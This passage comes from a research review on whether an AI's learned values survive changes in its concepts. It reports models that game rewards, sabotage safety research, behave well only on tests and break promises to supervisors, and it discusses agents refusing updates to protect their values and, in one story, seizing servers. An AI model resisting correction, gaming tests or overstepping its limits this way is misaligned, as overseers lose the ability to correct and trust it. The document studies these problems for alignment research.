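The networks' early training clearly still mattered after later training, but the order of the two rounds mattered mainly when the goals shared a feature. Across all 298 networks in the study, including some trained with distracting objects, the full model predicted the favourite in 88% of pairs. Accuracy was 77% for a version that left out the first round of training, and 87% for one that included both rounds but not their order. Each network had fewer than 5 million parameters, so these results can't show whether path-dependence fades in very large networks.

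The networks appear to have extended the value to unfamiliar objects, because their choices depended on how similar those objects were to the ones they had trained on. But the second round trained the value further, which a direct test would have to avoid. A green object also looked new to these networks but didn't require a new concept.

### The same code in a different setting

In the mazes, similarity depended on colour and shape, but for a language model it can depend on what the training seems to be about. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models on code with security flaws that the user was not warned about. The models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions, and some asserted that humans should be enslaved. This broad change in behaviour after training on one narrow task is called *emergent misalignment*. It largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues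 presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to a small set of internal directions that represent kinds of character and were in the model before the harmful training began. Ordinary training on the harmful data produced a misalignment rate of 27.7%. When the researchers removed these directions from the model's activity throughout training, the rate was 0.0%. Adding them to a model that had received no harmful training raised its rate to as much as 45.4%.

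This result most resembles reinterpretation among the four outcomes. A broad concept, something like "the kind of character who harms people", seems to start controlling the model's behaviour, and the model answers familiar questions differently. But the model already had that concept before the experiment. The experiment changes the model's values through training and leaves its world model largely alone, which is the opposite of what a direct test needs. It does support one of Soares's worries, that a value can attach to something quite different from what the trainers intended.

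Researchers still disagree about the cause of emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes three kinds of explanation. Training may strengthen a hidden bad character, the model may respond to the intent or context the data implies, or the training process itself may favour broad changes. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) supports the third explanation by citing Soligo and colleagues, who argue that training finds the broad solution more easily than the narrow one. If they are right, emergent misalignment may be better evidence of what is easy to learn than of how the model interpreted its training data.

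### Good behaviour in chat and in tests

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Reward hacking means earning reward by cheating, for example by making a program's tests pass without solving the problem. A model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research. After ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned in agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools to carry out a job over many steps.

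Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested three common remedies for the broad misalignment that training on harmful data can cause. They mixed harmless examples into the harmful data, trained the model on good behaviour afterwards, or added a prompt during training that gave an innocent reason for the bad behaviour. With each remedy, models could pass standard tests, but when a prompt resembled the harmful data, they showed the same broad misalignment as models trained without the remedy.

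This is fragmentation by context, and it closely resembles the renewal of fear in rats. In both cases, nothing had changed the learner's concepts. The safety training also targeted the behaviour itself, so these experiments show that a disposition can survive an attempt to remove it, but they didn't test what would happen to it if the world model changed.

Reward hacking doesn't always spread to other kinds of behavior. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned some ways to cheat in particular contexts and could sometimes find new ones in unfamiliar environments, but didn't become more generally misaligned.

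To recognise a test, a model has to distinguish it from real use, which can look almost the same. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) credits the term "evaluation awareness" to Needham and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from those of ordinary use. It also describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues made a model behave more as it would in real use by altering its internal activity.

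A model might learn to behave well on "tasks", later come to divide tasks into tests and real work, and continue to behave well only on tests. That would be fragmentation after a concept split, as could happen to the woman's concern for her family. But these studies don't follow a model through the split. They compare a finished model's behaviour in two settings, and its developers may have been rewarding its behaviour the whole time it was learning to tell those settings apart.

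A difference in behaviour may reflect different factual beliefs rather than different values. A model may act differently because it thinks nobody will really get hurt, so a test of old cases has to hold such beliefs fixed, which can be hard. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes between clues in the environment and clues in the task that a model is being tested. Testers can make the environment more realistic, but some of the dangerous tasks they need to test are ones that nobody is likely to give a model yet, so a model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone.

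### Do concepts stay in place during further training?

If further training altered a network's concept of a diamond, a value that depended on this concept could stop being about diamonds, even if nobody had tried to change the value. Researchers often look for a concept as a *direction*, a pattern of internal activity that grows stronger when the concept is present. They detect it with a *probe*, a simple classifier fitted to the network's activity. If a probe fitted to an early version of a model still works on a later one, the later version probably represents the concept in a similar way.

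Probes fitted to one version of a model usually still work on later versions. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) fitted a probe for truth to the base version of Mistral-7B and used it on the version trained to follow instructions. On statements about cities, it was right 95.8% of the time, compared with 95.9% for a probe fitted to the later version. On statements about Spanish translations, the old probe did better than the new one, 88.8% to 84.1%. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful prompts also work on successor models, even though the internal representation has rotated.

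How far concepts move depends on the training. In *Capsule Lens* (2026), 200 steps of reinforcement learning moved the concepts in one layer by a cosine distance of 0.018 to 0.033, or roughly 11 to 15 degrees. Two random directions in so large a space would be about 90 degrees apart. According to *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026), reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers largely preserved the directions for alignment-related concepts, whereas training on example answers shifted and weakened several of them. Bigger shifts accompanied bigger changes in behaviour, but this doesn't show which caused which.

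Concepts can change more while a model is first learning them. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for traits such as "evil" and "sycophantic" were distinct early in pretraining but kept changing before they settled. The world model develops most during pretraining, but developers haven't yet tried to train any values into the model, so there are no such values to test.

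*Objective Matters* (2026) also provides some evidence about what a control copy might do. It trained a model on school mathematics problems and measured traits such as narcissism before and after. With small and medium amounts of training, most changes were too small to distinguish from chance. With more training, the result depended on the method, and methods that kept the model close to its original behaviour changed the traits least. A researcher who found that a value had changed after chemistry lessons would have to show that it changed more than it would have after irrelevant lessons.

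A concept can also stay in place but stop affecting what the model does. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined how models represent the authorship of a text. After further training, probes could still read this information well at the words of the text, but in four of the six model families it had become harder to read at the point where the model forms its answer. This is like the child who looks at a pouch without her juice shard becoming active. If a learned value depended on such a concept, the result could be fragmentation, but the experiment tested a model's judgments about authors, not anything it had learned to pursue.

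Even a perfectly accurate probe may not identify what drives a model's behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the best direction for detecting truthfulness or sentiment with the best direction for changing the model's behaviour. The two differed in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. After transfer from one model to another, probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance accuracy, but steering directions lost more of their effect in 11 of 12 pairs of models. A probe that still works is therefore weaker evidence that a value has survived than it seems, and shows at most that extension is still possible.

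### Changing what a model believes

The most promising tool for the middle step of a direct test is *synthetic document finetuning*. Researchers write thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook passages that treat a claim as true, then train a model to predict their text. Afterwards, the model tends to behave as if it believed the claim, even though the researchers haven't rewarded any of its choices. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found that the documents' apparent credibility had little effect on learning. It mattered more that they were consistent and stated the claim clearly.

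*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested how deep such a change goes. The researchers trained a large language model, Llama-3.3-70B, on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The model then described cheating favourably, even when challenged, and judged its own cheating less harshly. The researchers then gave it 103 coding problems with faulty tests, which let it earn reward by cheating. If the documents had really changed what cheating meant to the model, learning to cheat shouldn't have made it behave worse in other ways.

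But the misalignment still spread. Models trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment after learning to cheat, while models that learned to cheat without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Telling the model in its training prompt that cheating was fine did keep the misalignment from spreading. That remedy may not be reliable, since Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, saw no measurable benefit from it in the models they tested.

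The documents did work when they introduced a link that the model didn't already have. Jose and Stastny wrote about 19,000 more documents, describing systems that cheat as preferring consequentialist answers (ones that judge actions by their results) to ethical questions. Models trained on these documents that then learned to cheat gave noticeably more consequentialist answers, while either step alone had little effect.

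So the documents could add an association but not remove an old one. This is a little like Wei Dai's account of people who learn physics. It also resembles fragmentation, because the model approved of cheating when asked about it but generalised from cheating as if it were bad. The experiment isn't a direct test, though, because the belief changed before the model learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny also used only one model and one set of tasks, and their documents contained very little text compared with the model's original training data.

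Teaching a network to value something may also change its picture of the world. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), models trained on emotional reactions to various situations became more likely to choose the beliefs that would explain those reactions. Training on neutral replies to the same situations didn't have this effect. A direct test should therefore check the network's concepts after the first step, when it learns the value, and not only after the second.

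### The nearest thing to a direct test

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests the sequence this report is about, in which a model first learns values and its beliefs then change. The researchers wanted to know whether reinforcement learning had taught a model to pursue the approval of its *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers, instead of what users or developers want. A model that pursues approval behaves the same as one that pursues what users or developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. The researchers therefore changed what a model believed about the grader and observed how its choices changed.

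The researchers first used documents that described the wishes of only one party, which didn't work. For example, one model had been trained to please OpenAI's leadership. It learned from the documents that an invented EU law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. The researchers then made two copies of each model and gave them opposite stories. In one story, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and the leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed.

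The experiments used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the job. The table shows how often each version broke its promise, over about 300 trials.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
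|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

For choices of coding style, Højmark and colleagues compare such rates using log-odds, so that differences near 0% and 100% count properly:

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

For the broken promises, this method gives a gap of about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. The late version was also much more sensitive to the grader's wishes in a second task, where it had an incentive to falsify reports. When the researchers already knew whom a model had learned to please, the method identified this correctly in most comparisons. The exception was a model that had learned to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

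The late version seems to have kept pursuing the same thing while its beliefs about how to get it changed. The documents gave the model new facts about the grader, not a new concept of one, so this only looks like extension. It is like telling the child that the juice is now in the fridge. Højmark and colleagues rely on the concepts staying the same, because the method works only if the model's idea of a grader matches the one in the documents. They expect it to match, since any capable model has good reason to distinguish whoever grades it from whoever uses it.

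The early version also shows how hard it is to change a belief without changing anything else. Both sets of documents made the model break its promise much less often than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent in general. Comparing two copies that have read similar documents helps cancel out such side effects, and a direct test could do the same.

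A modest change to this experiment would bring it much closer to testing what happens to a learned value when the model's world model changes. The model could read documents explaining that "the grader" is really two systems, one that runs the tests and one that reads the model's reasoning. A control copy would read equally long documents about a single grader. The old cases would be tasks on which both systems approve of the same answer, and the new cases would be tasks on which they disagree. If the model made the same choices as before in the old cases, and in the new cases favored whichever system was more like the grader it knew, its value would have extended. If its choices varied with how the task reminded it of the two systems, the value would have fragmented. If it began to ignore the tests even in tasks where it used to work to pass them, it would have reinterpreted "the grader"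 as the system that reads its reasoning. Given Jose and Stastny's results, the researchers would also need to check that the new distinction affected more than the model's answers to questions about it.

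## Can training or design make a value survive the change?

Researchers have suggested several ways to prevent a model's value from breaking apart when the model learns, for example, that "the grader" is actually two systems. These range from choosing the training tasks more carefully to letting the agent protect itself.

### Form the value early and reward it widely

Turner's diamond story implies that trainers can help a value survive by attaching it to a clear concept before the agent understands its training, then rewarding the agent for acting on it in as many kinds of situation as they can. This mainly keeps the value from fragmenting by context, and helps less if the concept itself splits.

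*Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters* (2023) objects that the recipe leaves the hardest choices open when the goal is an AI that cares about human values and not just diamonds. If the training tasks are all simple, the agent can do well with rules that never refer to people. If they get hard too quickly, it may learn nothing, or learn rules that help somewhat but aren't what the trainers wanted. In the comments, the author gives the example of someone who learns chess by playing Stockfish, a very strong chess program, and is rewarded for each piece she captures. She would learn to trade pieces but would never learn to win, because the reward is for captures.

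The trainers also have to decide what the tasks are about. They could reward the agent for being kind to individuals or to groups, over days or over decades, and they could confront it with ethical dilemmas or keep these rare. Each choice would produce different shards. The post's standard is a choice that people have good reason to trust, even if it isn't the best possible one.

Timing also matters, because once the agent reflects and starts protecting its values, the concepts it has at that point will guide it from then on. It will lock in crude goals if this happens too early, and will already have learned to exploit flaws in the reward if it happens too late. The post doesn't discuss ontology shifts, but they make the timing harder to get right. An agent that locks in its values early has most of its conceptual changes ahead of it, and will get no further reward to settle how its values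 apply to the new cases those changes raise.

Turner replied that he had raised many of these questions himself. He thought it quite plausible that the approach needs little more work because values form easily and robustly, though he didn't claim to know this. The author asked how anyone would find out. A method can tolerate only a limited range of mistakes, and the size of designers' mistakes depends on how well they understand their choices. The author expected them to misunderstand several choices, which would reduce the chance of success exponentially. For example, if each of ten independent choices has a 90% chance of being good enough, the chance that all ten are is about 35%.

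Another commenter, a supporter of shard theory, was less worried because they thought almost any human-friendly values would prevent the worst outcomes, and trainers could work out the details as they went. They also doubted that values would lock in, since their own moral views still change. The author answered that something can go well in people without happening by default in an AI. By lock-in, the author meant what stops a person from taking heroin when they know how strongly it would act on their brain's reward system.

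In a comment on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, another reader argued that a system's values depend much more on its training data than on its learning algorithm, so controlling the data is practically the same as controlling the values. That may be true for cases the data cover, but no number of examples with slow-moving objects could teach an agent whether to value rest mass or relativistic mass.

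### Score outcomes only in the original concepts

Designers could instead let the agent build any new models but have it assign value only through its original concepts. This guards against reinterpretation because the value is never redefined in terms of new concepts. A robot could use chemistry to find diamonds, but it would still judge what it found by its old idea of a diamond. Wei Dai thinks people do something similar when they learn physics and keep judging their lives in everyday terms.

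The agent would also keep the faults of its old concepts. Suppose it protects living things but starts with the concept of Carey's preschooler, who thinks cars are alive and hasn't yet grouped plants with animals. After learning biology, the agent could explain why a tree is alive and a car isn't, but it would still protect the car and cut down the tree.

The design has a worse problem when the old concept no longer tracks anything. The agent still needs some way to score new states in old terms, such as de Blanc's translation map $\phi$. Suppose it values the happiness of ghosts, and nothing in its new model has any bearing on ghosts. The map then has no reason to treat one new state $s$ differently from another, so $\phi(o\mid s)$ is the same for every $s$, and the translated score is a constant:

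$$U'(s)=\sum_o \phi(o)\,U(o)$$

With a perfect map, the agent would have no preference between any two plans, and its value would lapse. But a map learned from data will contain small errors. Say every plan should score 0.5, and errors shift the scores by up to 0.01 either way. An agent that always takes the plan with the highest score will choose one purely because of an error, and pursue it as determinedly as if there really were ghosts to please. For the value to lapse harmlessly, the agent would have to notice that the differences in score are no bigger than the map's errors and stop acting on them.

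### Keep several extensions of the old concept

Armstrong's work on model splintering starts from the need to notice when a concept has broken down. *Model splintering formalism* (2020) defines a model by a set of features, a set of environments and a probability distribution over those environments. In a model of gemstones, the features might be clarity, hardness and chemical makeup, and the environments would be the combinations of these that the model allows. When the agent moves to a finer model, one old environment can correspond to several new ones, and a goal that used to be clear may now be open to different interpretations.

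Suppose an AI earns reward when detectors report less carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Low readings and low carbon dioxide normally go together. Once the AI can tamper with the detectors, it can get low readings without lowering carbon dioxide. Its whole history of reward is consistent with either the goal of low readings or the goal of low carbon dioxide.

To catch this kind of change, the agent has to monitor its own concepts as well as watch for unfamiliar inputs. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs alone would go off when the toddler saw her first green apple, although her concepts were fine, and it could miss a change in how she classified fruit she had seen many times.

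Armstrong proposes that when an agent finds a break, it should do what he calls *concept extrapolation*. The agent forms several extensions of the old concept that agree on the old cases, then looks for new cases where they disagree. In those cases, it acts cautiously or asks a person. The table shows how this could work for an agent that used to value diamonds and now has two possible interpretations of that value.

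| Option | Score if "diamond" means the carbon lattice | Score if it means a clear, brilliant stone |
|---|---|---|
| One cut diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Five pieces of moissanite | 0 | 5 |
| Twenty diamond-coated drill bits | 20 | 0 |

If the agent averaged the two columns, it would make drill bits, which come out at 10. A cautious agent could judge each option $a$ by the lowest score that any extension $U_i$ gives it, and choose the option where this is highest:

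$$\max_a\,\min_i\,U_i(a)$$

The agent would then make the cut diamond, the only option that has value on both readings. This preserves its earlier judgments and prevents a single new concept from determining its choices unnoticed.

In 2023, Armstrong and colleagues reported that an agent using concept extrapolation had solved CoinRun, a video game used to test for this kind of mistake. In training, the coin is always at the right end of the level, so an agent can earn the same reward by going right as by going for the coin. Their agent needed no new reward after the coin moved. But only the coin's position changed, as with the cheese in the maze, so the agent didn't need a new concept.

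Caution rules out more options as the list of extensions grows. If the agent adds a third extension, under which only stones from the ground count as diamonds, then a diamond it makes in a laboratory also scores 0, and nothing it could manufacture is worth making. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, mentions that an AI might come to dislike every option and do nothing until it is outcompeted. But a short list may leave out the meaning that people intended.

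Asking a person may not settle the matter either, because she may never have considered the question. The AI would have to explain the new concepts to her first, and its explanation could decide her answer. Byrnes (2026) points out in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that people's goals are underdetermined and can be manipulated. He finds it very hard to draw a principled line between informing someone and manipulating her.

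### Attach the value to a concept by hand

Byrnes's *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023) begins with a person who becomes obsessed with the moon. Someone she hugely admires tells her that the moon is the best thing there is, and from then on every thought involving the moon appeals to her. She collects moon-themed trading cards and might volunteer for a lunar mission. Byrnes's simple model of this treats a thought as a combination of concepts, each with its own value $v_i$ and a weight $w_i$ for how much it contributes:

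$$V(\text{thought})=\sum_i w_i v_i$$

If "moon" is worth 10 and "poster on the wall" is worth 0, and each has a weight of one half, the thought of a moon poster is worth 5.

Byrnes proposes that developers let an AI learn until it has a concept of human flourishing, then find the neural activity that corresponds to the concept and edit its value to be extremely high. They could set the value of everything else to zero, or let the other values fade while the AI learned to value whatever helps people flourish. They would have to make the edit after the concept had formed but before the AI was able and willing to resist.

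Byrnes chose "human flourishing" over "being helpful" partly because the neural activity for it is easier to find. Developers could show the AI videos in which people talk about human flourishing and see which neurons respond. To find the activity for "I am being helpful", they would need to catch the AI when it was sincerely helpful and not pretending. The neurons that respond to the videos might instead represent somebody saying the words, so Byrnes would check what else activates them and what they connect to.

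The plan guards against the kind of initial mistake Soares fears, in which reward attaches a value to something the trainers never intended, but it does nothing about later changes to the concept. Byrnes expects that as the AI learns and the world changes, "human flourishing" will no longer refer to a coherent group of things, and that the AI will then somehow decide what it cares about, with no control by the developers over the result. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* (2023) is more favourable, describing Byrnes's plan as one of two that are unusually specific and practical, though it acknowledges that plenty could go wrong.

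### How long should the correction go on?

Developers could also keep rewarding the agent, so that its values get corrected as its concepts change. Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, weighs this against stopping the rewards. He distinguishes learning that improves the world model, such as finding out that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, from learning that changes what the agent wants, such as trying a new activity and enjoying it. An AI has to keep learning about the world to be of much use, but its developers could switch off or limit the changes to its desires.

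If reward never stops updating an AI's desires, they will fit the reward function better and better, flaws included. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting. For example, an AI rewarded for human approval may find that it gets more reward by kidnapping people's families and demanding approval. Continued reward does have an advantage after an ontology shift, because it scores new cases that the old concept left open. But those scores depend on what the reward function measures, which may not be what anyone wanted from the new concept.

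Under-sculpting means that training stops shaping the agent's values too soon. One minor risk is that the agent's final values may depend on accidents of its training, perhaps even on the random seed. Byrnes considers the major risk to be concept extrapolation, the problem of extending a learned concept to cases that fit only part of it. Suppose the AI values human flourishing and could talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith. Doing so fits some of what people associate with flourishing and conflicts with the rest. A person in that position would think it over and keep consulting her own social feelings. The AI might form a preference more or less at random, or it might drop the confused concept and build new ones that it has no feelings about. In the second case, its value would lapse even though there were still people to help.

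He thinks people underestimate this danger because they wrongly believe the concept of "human flourishing" extends well to strange futures by itself. The phrase is largely a synonym for "good", so when people ask whether a strange future counts as flourishing, they consult their whole moral sense and get a sensible answer. An AI without human social feelings would have only the concept to consult.

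A reader objected that models such as Claude Opus can already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar situations, using moral intuitions they got from human writing and later training, and that people also learn much of their morality from culture. For example, hardly anyone before the 18th century had the intuitions behind utilitarianism, yet some people now feel them strongly. Byrnes had partly anticipated this objection. He thinks language models handle science-fiction scenarios well because the internet is full of people's reactions to science fiction, so these cases aren't really new to them. By his standard, a new case is one as unfamiliar as the modern world would be to an ancient Egyptian.

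There may be a middle course, in which reward corrects a value in some situations and leaves it alone in others. Byrnes thinks human compassion works like this. He proposes that the brain uses inborn responses to faces and voices to learn to detect other people, and that it adjusts this detector only when someone is actually there. Getting away with small harms to absent strangers therefore doesn't train compassion away, and the detector still responds when a person merely thinks of somebody suffering. That could be why most people wouldn't destroy a planet of peaceful aliens for a bubble tea, even if nobody would ever know.

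If Byrnes is right, this lets a value extend far beyond the cases that formed it. But compassion doesn't reliably extend even to people whose suffering we see. The same reader observed that slavery troubled almost nobody for most of history, though many people saw slaves suffer every day.

Some researchers hope to avoid the choice by finding a concept so precise that no discovery could make it ambiguous. Byrnes doesn't think this is obviously doomed, but he doesn't know of one that would work. The concept would have to stay precise in every future the AI could bring about, be safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly, and be useful for protecting society from other AIs.

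Researchers also disagree about how bad a failure of concept extrapolation would be. Some expect human extinction, while others expect a good future that falls short of what it could have been. Byrnes leans towards expecting blatant failure, partly because he thinks a better understanding of the world will overturn most common-sense ideas of what is good, though he admits he has no crisp argument for this. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, he says he really dislikes how his 2023 plan clashes with continuous learning and concept extrapolation, and that he isn't sure he still stands by everything in one of his two posts on the subject that year.

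### Let the agent guard its own values

In Turner's story, the agent takes over this work from its trainers by testing updates on an isolated copy of itself. Several copies of its current version watch for changes in the test copy's values. If they find a large change they can't interpret, the agent refuses the update, for example by temporarily setting its learning rate to zero. If it notices only later that its values have drifted, it can restore a backup, as long as it still wants to.

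Byrnes describes a simpler precaution that people also take. He has never smoked because he doesn't want to become someone who craves cigarettes. He thinks AIs will usually want to protect their values this way, just as someone campaigning for nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that made them blissfully content with the world as it is. But he doesn't think this is inevitable, because people are often glad that their desires changed as they got older. For developers, the habit is good only if the AI's values are good, because it would also protect bad values from correction.

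It would also keep a shallow value from becoming a better one. In his 2023 plan, Byrnes says that someone who loves the moon wouldn't make herself believe that the moon is a paper circle taped to her ceiling, because her current values would reject the idea. A commenter on *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* reversed the example. Suppose she already believes the paper circle is the moon. If someone tells her that the moon is really a huge rock far beyond her reach, accepting this would mean giving up a moon she can easily protect for one she probably can't. Her current values reject this idea too, so she goes on believing that the paper circle is the moon. The commenter thought people do this all the time, for instance when they say they value peace and harmony but are just avoiding conflict, which makes the conflict harder to resolve.

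This matters for ontology shifts because the agent has to state its checks in some set of concepts. A check such as "restore the backup if the new version would make fewer diamonds" requires a count of the diamonds. If the old version counts them from the new version's internal states, it may not be able to read those states, and it could flag every real advance in physics as a problem. If the new version counts them, it will use its own current concept of a diamond and pass the check.

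The agent could avoid both problems by writing its checks in terms of what its camera records. It could store 1,000 scenes and its choices in them, and accept an update only if the new version makes the same choices. This is the test of old cases, and it should catch many fragmented or reinterpreted values. It can't catch a change that shows up only in new cases, because the agent has no stored choices to compare with the new version's.

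It also matters which version of the agent supplies the stored choices. If each version only has to agree with the previous one in 99% of the scenes, a different 1% could change each time, and after 100 updates the agent might have reversed every choice without failing a check. Comparing each version with the original prevents this, but it permanently limits how far later versions can depart from the choices of the oldest and least knowledgeable one.

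Turner's rule of refusing updates that the agent can't interpret is safest, but the updates that replace old concepts are probably among the hardest to interpret, so the agent would refuse much of what it could learn. The agent in Turner's story can go slowly because by then it has taken over the world's servers and removed its rivals. An AI that still had competitors would be under pressure to accept the new concepts first and check its values afterwards.

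The agent could consult an archived copy of its earlier self about the new cases. The copy could look at a diamond-coated drill bit through the same camera and say whether it wanted the bit. But if the question depended on a distinction the copy had never learned, someone would have to teach it the new concept first, and the copy would then have gone through the change it was supposed to judge.
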